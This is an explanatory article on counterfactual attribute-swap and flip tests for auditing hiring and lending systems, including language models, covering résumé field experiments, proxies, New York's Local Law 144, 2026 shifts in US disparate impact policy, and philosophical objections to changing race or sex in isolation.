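# What counterfactual input perturbation can and cannot reveal in model audits

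## How changing one detail of an input became an audit method

In counterfactual input perturbation, an auditor changes one detail of the input to an automated decision system and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The auditor sends the model a job advertisement and a résumé in the name of Emily Walsh, and asks whether to invite the applicant to an interview. Then the auditor changes the name to Lakisha Washington and sends everything again. If the model answers yes the first time and no the second, the difference must come from the name or from any randomness in the model's answers, because the applicant's schooling and work history are the same in both.

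A *model audit* is a structured check of how a model behaves, made by its developer, a customer, a researcher or a regulator. The exercise with the two résumés is a very small audit. It requires only *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's internals, which anyone with a paid account for a commercial model has. Race is the *protected attribute* here, a characteristic that should not affect a decision, according to the law or the auditor. The résumé does not state the applicant's race, so the auditor relies on a *cue*, text that signals group membership. Cues include the name "Lakisha", a passage in dialect, and a plain label such as "a 60-year-old woman".

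The two résumés form a *counterfactual pair*, meaning two inputs built to differ in one chosen respect and match in all others. An *attribute swap* is the edit that turns one into the other, such as replacing "he" with "she" throughout a reference letter. A *flip test* checks whether the decision changes between the two inputs, such as whether a loan model approves an application marked "male" and rejects an otherwise identical one marked "female". (FlipTest, written as one word, is a specific published method.) *Persona substitution* changes who the user claims to be, or whom the model is told to play, while the task stays the same. An auditor might ask the same question about a tax deduction first as a student and then as a retired judge.

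### Experiments on employers

The method predates model audits. In the late 1960s, British sociologists sent matched pairs of actors to apply for the same homes and jobs, and by 1970 others were using written applications instead. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the American use of the word "audit" to housing studies in the 1970s, in which government economists looked for racial discrimination by landlords.

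*An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) describes the audit study as a field experiment for cases where surveys and interviews draw out socially acceptable answers. Employment statistics are also limited because employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so a gap between Black and White workers with similar recorded skills may come from something missing in the records. Using live actors avoids that problem, but no two people match in every respect, and the actors know what the study is about. They also cost so much that studies use few pairs, so one badly matched pair can drive the result.

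Paper applicants avoid most of these problems. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They typically sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and tested them on people in public places in Chicago. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not read that way.

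Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms, and a White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Because names were assigned to résumés at random, the name caused the gap. Most individual advertisements revealed no difference, because in 83% of cases nobody got a call. The gap arises because 8.4% of employers favoured White applicants, while 3.5% favoured Black ones.

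In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters enlarged the design in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* to measure discrimination at individual companies. They planned to send four pairs of applications to each of 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large firms, with each firm's jobs in different counties. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Of the roughly 83,600 applications sent, employers responded within 30 days to 25.1% of those with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the evidence was strong enough to identify 23 companies as discriminating. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

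### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that does not mention the attribute falls more heavily on one group and the employer cannot show that the business needs the rule. Kline and colleagues cite a 2019 federal lawsuit of each kind. In the disparate treatment case, staff at two branches of a retail chain had allegedly told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, a trucking company gave all applicants the same physical test, and the government alleged a disparate impact on women.

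The second idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*. The Court drew a sharp line between the two ideas later, in the *Teamsters* case of 1977. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022), a law journal article, regards that split as a mistake that pushed aside the statute's economic purpose, parity for Black workers. The split still stands, and it matters for anyone reading an audit.

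Résumé experiments measure disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues add that the employer's motive makes no difference, so rejecting Black applicants because of a belief about average productivity counts as much as rejecting them out of dislike. They say it is unclear whether statistics from such experiments could win a court case without other evidence.

A flip test on a model has the same target. It can catch a model that marks applicants down for a Black-sounding name. But a model that ignores names will pass, even if it rejects one group far more often because it relies on proxies, which are features such as postcode that correlate with the protected attribute. To measure disparate impact, auditors usually compute an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 0.75, and under a long-standing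 federal rule of thumb, anything below four-fifths is a warning sign. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish such a ratio. A "bias audit" under that law therefore doesn't have to include any attribute swaps.

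### From employers to software

In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney ran an early name test on software by comparing the advertisements that Google showed alongside different names. According to Penn HCI's teaching slides on AI auditing, the advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for White-sounding ones. A year later, Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms in general this way. They doubted that reading the code would reveal much, because it was unlikely to contain a line that tests for race and then discriminates. A program may behave badly only on particular data, so the investigator has to feed it data and observe the results. One of their designs, the "sock puppet" audit, uses computer programs in place of the actors in the old experiment. The researcher creates false users who differ in a chosen respect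 and records what the platform shows each of them.

Software engineers arrived at much the same procedure from their own direction. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, treated a decision program as a black box that takes a list of characteristics and returns one of two answers. Write S(x, a) for the program's decision on an applicant with protected attribute a and other characteristics x. The program is causally fair with respect to the attribute if

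S(x, a) = S(x, a′) for every x and every pair of values a and a′.

The tool Themis generates applicants at random, runs the program on each one, then changes the attribute and runs the program again. The share of applicants whose decision changes is the program's causal discrimination score. For an attribute with two values, this score equals the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the two inputs receive different decisions.

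Earlier work had mostly compared groups. If a program gives loans to 30% of applicants under 40 and to 40% of older ones, its group discrimination score is 10%. Galhotra and colleagues show how such a score can miss discrimination. If a lender approves a random 30% of its purple applicants and the 30% of its green applicants with the most savings, the group score is zero because the approval rates are equal, even though the lender applies different rules to the two groups. Opposite biases can also cancel out, much as they did in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, where some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

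The cancelling occurred in practice. The team ran Themis on twenty trained programs, using census records and German credit records. Twelve of the programs came from research on avoiding discrimination. One decision tree, trained on the census data to be fair with respect to gender, had a group score of only 0.52% on gender. Its causal score was 11.27%, meaning that changing only the gender reversed the decision for about one applicant in nine. Its causal score on race, which the fairness training had not covered, was 38.40%.

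Testing combinations of attributes multiplies the number of runs, but Themis can skip many of them. If changing sex alone flips an applicant's decision, that applicant also counts as a flip when the test allows sex, race or both to change. Adding an attribute to the set therefore never lowers the score, so once a small set exceeds the auditor's threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that contains it. In its developers' trials, this cut the number of causal tests by a factor of 148 on average, though a few extreme cases raised that figure and the geometric mean was about 26.

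Later tools guided the search for flips. Aequitas, as *Fairway* (2020) describes it, samples inputs at random until some expose discrimination, then changes those inputs further to find more. Researchers at IBM used symbolic execution, which works out which inputs send a program down which path. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that their method produced 3.72 times as many successful test cases as Themis across 12 benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 papers for *Fairness Testing* (2022) and found that 89% of the publications on the subject had appeared since 2019.

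### Language models

Themis needed an input with labelled fields and a program trained for the task. A language model takes ordinary text and will rate a job applicant when instructed to, without task-specific training, so auditors could use résumés again. Gaebler and colleagues name three teams that had already proposed the experiment for algorithms, led by Tamkin (2023), Veldanda (2023) and Haim (2024). Gaebler's team used real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each of 801 dossiers, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and had eight language models rate them all.

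Later studies have been larger and have paid more attention to the design of the audit itself. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the experiment by Kline and colleagues to fourteen models, with 24,024 pairs of applicants for each. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write the résumés as well, because writing pairs by hand is too slow when a company retrains its system every few weeks or months. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examines how much an audit's format affects its result, for example whether the model evaluates candidates one at a time or side by side.

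Much of the method's appeal is that a flip test works without the owner's code or training data. Most of the algorithms that worry regulators are proprietary, as Northeastern University's *Towards Methodologies and Tools for Conducting Algorithm Audits* notes. The auditor also decides what differs between the two inputs. When a model gives one group of real applicants higher scores, that group may be better qualified. Gaebler and colleagues ran their name swaps because impact ratios could not show whether qualifications explained the gap.

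A flip test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, because it only checks whether the two outputs agree. Some fairness measures compare error rates between groups, which requires a record of who turned out to be a good employee or repaid the loan, and no such record exists for rejected applicants. But someone using a flip test must first judge that the decision should not depend on the attribute. As a counterexample, Galhotra and colleagues give a program for recognising cats, which should discriminate between cats and dogs.

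A model is also much easier to test this way than an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names without revealing the experiment, so they sent different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences over thousands of applications. Their experiment measures an average gap, but it cannot show what a given employer would have done with Lakisha's résumé if it had carried Emily's name. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection, and sent their applications over thirteen months. An auditor can run both versions of one résumé through a model that keeps no memory between sessions within seconds, and repeat the test a hundred times to see how much the answers vary when the input stays the same. The test costs little and takes up no recruiter's time.

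The field experiments have one advantage over most of these audits, which is that they studied decisions actually being made. Bertrand and Mullainathan observed employers filling real vacancies, whereas Gaebler and colleagues wrote their own instructions for the models and built their own screening procedure, for a school district that, as far as they knew, used no algorithm to evaluate applicants.

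## What an attribute swap isolates, and the proxies it leaves in place

An attribute swap measures how far a decision depends on the attribute itself while everything else about the applicant stays the same. Write f(x, a) for the model's output on an applicant with protected attribute a and other features x. For that applicant, the swap gives the difference

f(x, a) − f(x, a′)

where a′ is another value of the attribute. This difference is the *direct effect*: the change in the decision when only the attribute or its cue changes and every other feature stays fixed. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou's condition for a causally fair program amounts to a direct effect of zero for every applicant.

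If the model outputs a score, the direct effect is measured in points. If it outputs a yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, the direct effect on one applicant is 1, 0 or −1, so auditors average it over many applicants. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the model approves six applicants only when they are listed as men and four only when they are listed as women. The average direct effect is 2 percentage points in favour of men, but the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes, is 10%.

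In a name swap on a résumé, x covers everything except the name, including the applicant's postcode, school, clubs, languages and choice of words. Some of these may be proxies for the attribute, which can carry its influence even when it is hidden or swapped. Both versions of the résumé have the same proxies, so a penalty for a certain postcode lowers both scores equally and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

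The *total effect* is the change in the decision when the attribute changes together with everything it influences. If x(a) stands for the features a person would have as a member of group a, the total effect splits into two parts:

f(x(a), a) − f(x(a′), a′) = [f(x(a), a) − f(x(a), a′)] + [f(x(a), a′) − f(x(a′), a′)]

The first bracket is the direct effect. The second is the effect through the other features, which a swap leaves out by design. It is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe the postcode or schooling that the same person would have had in another group. Counterfactual fairness requires decisions to stay the same when both the attribute and the features it affects change, so testing it requires a causal model to estimate those features. In practice, auditors usually compare the average outcomes of real groups. The difference between those averages equals the average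 total effect only if group membership itself produced the differences in features.

### A lender that uses postcodes

Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in certain postcodes, where 80% of group A and 30% of group B live, and rejects everyone else. The application form has a box for the applicant's group, so an auditor changes the entry in that box and resubmits each application. No decision changes, however many applications the auditor tests, because the lender's program ignores the box. Yet the lender approves 80% of group A and only 30% of group B.

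The opposite case is just as easy to build. Another lender approves applicants who score at least 60 points. It gives 60 points for a listed postcode, up to 40 for savings, and a bonus of 30 for being in group B. Each group has 100 applicants. In group A, the 80 from listed postcodes pass and the other 20 fail, since savings alone can't get them to 60. In group B, the 30 from listed postcodes pass, and so do 50 of the other 70, who have enough savings to reach 60 with the bonus. The lender therefore approves 80 people from each group.

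A flip test reveals a problem here that an audit of approval rates misses. If the auditor relabels group B's applicants as A, those 50 people lose their loans. If 10 of the 20 rejected applicants in group A have similar savings, relabelling them as B gets them approved. That makes 60 flips in 200 pairs, all favoring group B.

| | Postcode lender | Bonus lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group A | 80% | 80% |
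| Approval rate, group B | 30% | 80% |
| B's rate divided by A's | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| Flip rate under a label swap | 0% | 30% |

So a clean flip test does not imply equal approval rates, and equal approval rates do not imply a clean flip test.

The bonus lender also shows that the direct effect depends on which applicants the auditor tests. Switching the label changes the approval rate by 50 percentage points among group B's applicants but only 10 among group A's, because most of group A would pass under either label. For the same reason, an auditor who tests a hiring model only on excellent résumés may see no decisions flip, even if the applicant's name affects the model's decisions in close cases.

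### Proxies in anonymised résumés

Many employers remove names before anyone reads an application, which leaves no name to swap but keeps the rest of the résumé. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how language models respond to what remains. They took 100 job advertisements from Singapore and had a model write one plain résumé for each. They then added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might mention Malay and a kompang drum ensemble, another Tamil and Bharatanatyam dance. They made five versions for each combination of four ethnicities and two genders, which produced 4,000 résumés in addition to the 100 plain ones. All the résumés for a given job had the same qualifications.

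In the notation above, Tan and colleagues moved the proxies out of x and deliberately changed them. A flip test can therefore detect a model's reliance on a proxy if the auditor thinks of that proxy and edits it.

Models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, scoring 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, where 1 is perfect. In a closer test, Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity from the languages line alone but needed more clues for gender. Its gender score was 0.474 with languages only, 0.774 with activities added, and 0.980 with volunteering and hobbies as well.

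The 18 models also treated the groups differently. Tan and colleagues had each model compare every marked résumé with the plain one for the same job, counting a tie as half a win. In gender-balanced occupations, the marked résumés won 64.8% of the time with Chinese markers, 60.8% with Caucasian, 59.3% with Malay and 58.0% with Indian. All four are above 50%, so the extra section helped a résumé whichever group's markers it contained, and the evidence of bias is the spread between the groups. When the models instead scored each résumé separately, the most and least favoured groups differed by about 6 percentage points in their chance of getting the top score for a job. Asking the models for an explanation first did not reliably narrow the gaps.

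Some of this may reflect a judgement about skills, since a robotics club can indicate an applicant's technical interests as well as gender. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison on four models, changing only the languages line. The version with Mandarin had the highest win rate in all four, though the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 13.3 in another. They had excluded advertisements that required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, and a recruiter there could think Mandarin useful even if the advertisement didn't require it. The experiment shows that the models responded to the proxy, but it can't fully separate a preference for an ethnic group from a preference for a language.

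Employers can easily delete languages from a résumé, but Tan and colleagues did not test whether this solves the problem, because they always removed the languages line last and so never looked at the other markers without it. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 20 base résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version listed English as the only language, and the versions of each résumé differed only in the final section. One version had no cultural markers. The other 30 suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, with two separately written passages for each background at each of three levels of obviousness.

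Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, read each résumé and named the applicant's likely background or answered that it was unclear. They named the intended group 75.7% of the time. With the most obvious cues, every model was right every time, so a test using only those cues would have found no difference between models. With the faintest cues, the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. Deleting a languages field does not prevent this inference, because the clues are spread through ordinary sentences about community work and interests.

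Chen and Xiao then looked for an effect on decisions and found that the result depended on whether the models could declare a tie. When forced to choose between two résumés, the models selected minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo comparator, which would be alarming in a real hiring process. But the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. They also favored résumés with a completed final section, regardless of cultural markers. They chose résumés with culturally neutral text in that section 64.8% of the time over the same résumé without the section, a higher rate than for résumés with any group's markers. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, the apparent discrimination disappeared, and seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

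They also had the models score each résumé against its job description. Any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The shortlisting decisions were less informative because most models shortlisted everybody, which left no variation in which a bias could appear. The audit that uses only excellent résumés has much the same problem.

A model can infer an attribute without using it. These nine models could often tell which résumé suggested a Vietnamese background, but on average they gave it practically the same score. An auditor who shows only that a model can guess applicants' ethnicity has shown that it could discriminate, and still has to test whether it does so in its decisions. Conversely, the postcode lender's program rejects most of group B without ever working out anyone's group.

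The small score differences can still have large consequences when an employer interviews only the top scorers. Tan and colleagues found that several models gave the groups similar scores, but tiny shifts in score still decided who reached the top. Chen and Xiao also checked top scores, but their estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion, and the ranking of groups changed from model to model. The two studies also used different countries, markers and models. Together they give good evidence that anonymised résumés still reveal group membership, but weaker evidence about how much this changes hiring.

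### Direct and systemic discrimination

A proxy can reflect earlier discrimination. If group B lives outside the favoured postcodes because landlords turned its members away, the postcode lender is passing on the landlords' discrimination. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) defines direct discrimination as different treatment of people whose records look the same to the decision-maker. Systemic discrimination is the part of a disparity that arises because direct discrimination in other decisions has already altered those records. Total discrimination combines the two.

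They illustrate the difference with an invented example. A nurse records a patient's medical history, and a doctor uses the notes to decide whether to recommend a cancer screening. An economist gives the doctor identical notes for Black and white patients and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for white patients. A colleague instead has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that white patients get slightly more recommendations, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language and the doctor doesn't fully correct for this. Someone who compares patients with the same cancer status finds a much larger gap in favour of white patients, because Black patients are less likely to know their family history.

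All three measurements are correct, but they hold different things fixed, and that choice even reverses the direction of the result. An attribute swap on a model corresponds to giving the doctor identical notes. It takes the existing record as given and doesn't examine how that record was produced.

Bohren and colleagues then measured the two parts in real hiring. In one experiment, they sent fictitious applications to American automotive firms. Applicants with distinctively white names were more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names, by 13 percentage points among applicants with no work experience and 4 points among those with one previous job. An ordinary résumé experiment on experienced workers would measure only the 4-point gap. But one previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points, and Black applicants were less likely to get that first job. The researchers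 used a survey of hiring managers and counts of local vacancies to estimate how much discrimination in the first round would lead to differences in experience by the second. These differences accounted for about half of the total discrimination in the second round, a half that swapping names alone would have missed.

In another experiment, Bohren and colleagues used language models to write letters of recommendation for fictitious applicants with male or female names, and the letters differed in wording. They then asked real hiring managers to rate three sets of applications: male names with letters written for men, female names with those same letters, and female names with letters written for women. Applicants with male names and male letters received wages 21% higher than applicants with female names and female letters. When the letters were the same, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically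 significant, so essentially all of the discrimination came through the letters.

The result matters for audits of automated hiring because models can both write résumés and screen them. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had five language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each under 40 different names. They removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, then trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of the remaining words. It could still reliably distinguish résumés written under male and female names, because the models had chosen different gender-neutral words for each. The differences in wording between German and Turkish names were much weaker. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether a screening model would act on the wording. If one did, swapping the name at the screening stage would not reveal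 it, because the rest of the résumé would stay the same.

Bohren and colleagues' framework also requires auditors to choose which earlier decisions to include when measuring systemic discrimination. An auditor who counts only discrimination by previous employers will get a different figure from one who also counts discrimination by schools and landlords. An attribute swap has the advantage of not requiring this choice, but only because it sets the contribution of every earlier decision to zero.

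### Selection rates under New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare outcomes instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores rather than decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

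In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.979. The gaps are larger when sex and race are combined. The tool selects 42.0% of Black men and 52.2% of white men, a ratio of 0.806, barely above the traditional four-fifths threshold. Native American women fall below it at 0.789, but the example includes only 17 of them, and the tool selects seven. Selecting one more would raise their ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which partly avoids ratios that depend on a single selection but also means overlooking small groups.

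These ratios reflect proxies as well as the direct effect. A hiring tool that worked like the postcode lender would have a ratio of 0.375, and an auditor could calculate it without knowing that postcodes were the reason. But a tool that worked like the bonus lender would have a perfect ratio of 1.00.

When a tool produces scores, the rule counts only who lands above the median. If the tool gives everyone nearly the same score, a consistent difference of a tenth of a point could put most of one group above the median and most of another below it. The reported ratio would show a large disparity, although the difference might never affect a hiring decision.

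The audit must normally use records of real applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, auditors may not use software to guess applicants' race or sex. They may use test data if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and the city has set no requirements for that data. If an auditor builds it from counterfactual pairs, every group has the same qualifications and the same proxies, so the ratio reflects only the direct effect. A tool that relied on postcodes could then have a ratio of 1.00 on test data and 0.375 on real applicants, and both could be published under the same name. The summary of results must explain where the data came from, so a careful reader could tell which kind was used.

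The law does not require an employer to act on a bad ratio. The guide refers employers to other federal, state and city laws against discrimination. Federal policy on disparate impact has changed considerably in 2026.

### US law on disparate impact at the end of 2026

Under the established reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, a worker could begin a disparate impact case by showing that a specific practice caused a large statistical disparity. The employer then had to show that the practice served a legitimate business purpose. The worker could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

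On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, rejected much of this. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026, Courthouse News Service) reports that the office concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow employers to be held liable for effects alone and push them towards decisions based on race. The office reads the law as covering only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Employers would only have to show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid purpose. A company whose model favoured nearby postcodes might do so by arguing that people with short commutes stay longer. *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (Hill,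 2026) reports that civil rights advocates fear the opinion will make it harder for Black workers to prove discrimination.

Other agencies have also pulled back from disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old disparate impact guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York's rule follows the EEOC's calculation method but states the formula in its own text, so a federal withdrawal would not change the city's requirements.

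Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind the courts. But they can expect less help from the federal government. On 19 October the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could also affect employment law.

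These changes strengthen the main reply to the complaint that swaps ignore proxies, which is that the direct effect is the right thing to measure if the legal question is whether a decision-maker treated people unequally because of race or sex. A selection-rate ratio mixes unequal treatment with differences in the applicant pool. If two applicants' schools treated them differently, that doesn't mean the employer did. The bonus lender has equal approval rates, and only the flip test exposes its rule of giving extra points for group membership. The Justice Department says disparate impact rules encourage this kind of decision.

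If a flip test shows that changing only the name reliably changes the decision, that is strong evidence of unequal treatment. Finding no change is much weaker evidence of equal treatment, because someone who wants to exclude a group can use a proxy. A lender could choose its postcodes specifically to exclude that group, and swapping the group label would still change no decisions.

*Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a Maryland case in which a group of parents contend that their school district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. Changing the race on an application would presumably not change the admissions decision under such a policy. A court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented among those admitted relative to their share of applicants. The Supreme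 Court will decide whether people who say a neutral policy targeted them must prove disproportionate harm.

An auditor who suspects a proxy can change the proxy itself. Moving an applicant from one postcode to another, with everything else fixed, shows whether the postcode drives the decision, and the selection rates show how much this affects each group. This could help in court, since the Justice Department's reading requires workers to prove that the challenged practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity. But real proxies occur together, so editing only the postcode may leave an applicant with a school, a commute and a work history that no longer fit the address. FlipTest instead compares people with realistic counterparts in the other group, so that many features change together.

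## Whether race or sex can be changed while everything else stays the same

Changing an applicant's recorded race or sex creates the same kind of mismatch as changing a postcode, but a more severe one. Measuring the direct effect means comparing an applicant with the same applicant in another group, and several legal scholars and philosophers doubt that "the same applicant, but white" describes a possible person. If they are right, an auditor who reports "the effect of race" has measured something other than that effect.

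Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection as an argument with three premises, although they reject its conclusion:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is *modular*, meaning that one can change race alone and trace what follows.
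3. Race is a social construction, so it is not modular.

It follows that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The first premise is close to American law. In a 2020 decision on Title VII, the Supreme Court described a test in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The second premise comes from how causal models work, since we can't use a model to tell which of two things had an effect if the model can't separate them. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

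### Race as a social category

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes the fullest case for the third premise in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch that follows the same logic as an audit study. In it, Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats him as a white man.

Statisticians already had two objections to calling race a cause. First, they usually define a cause as something an experimenter could apply to a person or withhold, such as a drug, and nobody can assign an adult a race. Second, Murphy's schooling, speech and humour all developed while he was living as a Black man, so an analyst who holds them fixed is holding fixed things his race has already affected.

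Kohler-Hausmann regards these as practical problems that an experimenter can avoid by sending out matching applications under different names. Her objection is about what "race" refers to. On the constructivist view, which she says academics now widely accept, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories and made skin colour and certain names markers of social position. An experimenter who treats race as something that can be added to an otherwise identical person mistakes the marker for the category. The marker also changes how people interpret everything else about an applicant, so a reader may interpret the same details differently in two applications that are otherwise identical.

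She also argues that "discrimination" is a *thick ethical concept*, a term that both describes an action and judges it, as "brutality" does. To apply it, people need to know how a society ranks its groups and have a moral view of what is fair given that ranking, neither of which they can get from a measured difference between two outcomes.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can produce evidence of discrimination, because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race. In her view, the evidence depends on that moral belief, and the experimenter has not isolated race. She also rejects the usual distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact, in which race causes the first and something merely correlated with race causes the second. If segregation is part of what race is, a lender that relies on segregated postcodes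 is not using a race-neutral fact.

### Features that make up a category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to the diagrams that computer scientists use to define fairness. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A standard causal model has two equations, where S is sex, D is department and A is admission:

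D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect of sex, an analyst imagines every applicant applying to the mathematics department and then changes only the sex on the form. This assumes that sex and choice of department are separate, and that sex would keep its meaning if the choice of department changed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some features are *constitutive* of a category, meaning they help make it what it is. August is part of what "summer" means in the northern hemisphere, so it does not cause summer in the way a thrown rock causes a window to break. They think religion shows the difference most clearly. Belief in the resurrection is part of being Catholic rather than a cause or effect of it, so it makes little sense to ask how employers treat Catholics after controlling for that belief. If every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass and went to temple on Saturdays, the causal diagram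 would imply that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects as before.

They end by explaining why this matters for fairness. Suppose an admissions officer turns away people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Her decision is irrational, and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the wider significance of sex discrimination because society does not sort people by their earlobes. It would gain that significance if schools and families began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. On this view, sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong because of the patterns that the Berkeley diagram treats as separate effects of sex.

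The argument is stronger for some features than for others. Few people would say that someone who rejected every Catholic belief was a Catholic, but a woman who applies to study mathematics is still a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that individual cases are irrelevant, because mathematics can be associated with men across a society even if many women study it. But they give no method for deciding which features are constitutive, and an auditor working with a real application form would need one.

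They also accept that an experimenter can easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and then record the decision. But they dispute that the result shows the effect of being Catholic with papal infallibility removed. Under their argument, auditors can still run a flip test but may be mislabeling its result.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that anyone who imagines an applicant with only her race changed is probably treating race as a biological essence. On that view, race could be changed like any other physical trait, but they regard the view as scientifically outdated. They also consider two alternatives. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social category worth keeping for the sake of fighting injustice, they say, it arguably can't be varied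 apart from that purpose. This last step is the weakest, because someone can believe that society invented race and still ask how a bank would treat a woman it took to be white.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's other argument, that counterfactuals about race are ambiguous, is harder to answer. On the account associated with the philosopher David Lewis, the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" is true if, among the circumstances in which she is not Latina, she is admitted in those most similar to the real ones. But it is unclear what makes circumstances similar. Nora could keep her actual school and grades, or she could keep her talent and effort and have the school and grades they would have led to if she belonged to another group. She might be admitted under one reading and not the other. Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to state which reading they use,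 what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and why it makes sense to keep nearly everything else about a person fixed.

### A women's association on a résumé

Changing only an applicant's sex is little trouble on a loan form that lists just income, debts and a box for sex. It is much harder if the résumé of an applicant named Emily includes the line "President, Women in Engineering". An auditor who changes Emily to Edward has to keep, remove or rewrite that line, and every option changes more than sex.

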